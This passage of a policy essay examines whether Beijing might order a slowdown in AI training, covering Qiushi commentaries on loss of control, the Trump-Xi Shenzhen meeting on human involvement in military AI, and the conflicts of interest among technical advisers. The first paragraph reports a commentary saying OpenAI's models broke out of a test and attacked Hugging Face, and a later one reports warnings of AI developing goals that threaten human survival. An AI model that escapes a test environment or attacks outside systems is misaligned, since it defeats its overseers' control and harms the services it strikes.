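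Official statements now express more concern about AI. Version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, and a senior CAC official has spoken of "extreme loss of control." In July a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, described how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It accepted that loss of control is a real risk, but called for faster governance while China continues to develop and use AI, and explicitly rejected refusing to develop the technology.

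*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi* published a stronger warning on 16 November, saying that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on this danger to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a burst of intelligence in a looser sense.

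Officials can learn from articles in *Qiushi* which worries are respectable. An official who warned about runaway AI in 2023 might have been dismissed as repeating American science fiction, but now he can cite a Party journal. This makes an order to slow down easier to imagine than it was a year ago, though such articles are still far from a limit on training.

Three days after the *Qiushi* article, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The short Chinese record of the meeting adds little. This commitment would limit how armies use AI, but a country could comply fully while training ever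 larger models. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Nothing since Shenzhen suggests that an order is close. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, an editorial published at the end of November in the state tabloid Global Times, ridiculed a New York Times essay that had predicted a Chinese panic over AI and a clampdown on its companies. The editorial argued that China was already combining support for innovation with safety measures. Chinese experts told the Hindustan Times that distrust between the two countries runs too deep for a bold agreement on AI. They expected that if American politicians slowed their own labs, they would impose a matching slowdown on China by cutting off chips. If the experts are right, Chinese labs may slow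 down without any order from Beijing, and Xi could blame Washington.

His own advisers may also discourage him. In the ChinaTalk forecasts, Lily said that everyone with the technical expertise to brief the government "also has a horse in the AI race." This is consistent with Lawfare's finding that lab leaders leave it to others to advise Beijing on AI's effects on society, because whether a model is dangerous is a technical question. "Everyone" is probably too strong, since some Chinese safety researchers work at universities and institutes. But an official who wants to know what the next large training run might produce will learn most from the people planning it.

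Those people can influence the decision without lying, because they can sincerely believe that their safeguards are adequate or that the real danger is an American lead. If Beijing decided to limit training, it would probably ask the same people how to measure a training run and where to set the limit. Their advice would not always favour speed, since a lab that was losing might recommend a limit strict enough to stop the leading lab. Rival advisers could also expose each other's exaggerations.

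A serious accident might persuade Xi more quickly than any adviser. Schaefer thought only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to openly released models. Based on Beijing's handling of Covid-19, she also expected it to keep what had happened secret. An order to slow training given then might be secret too.
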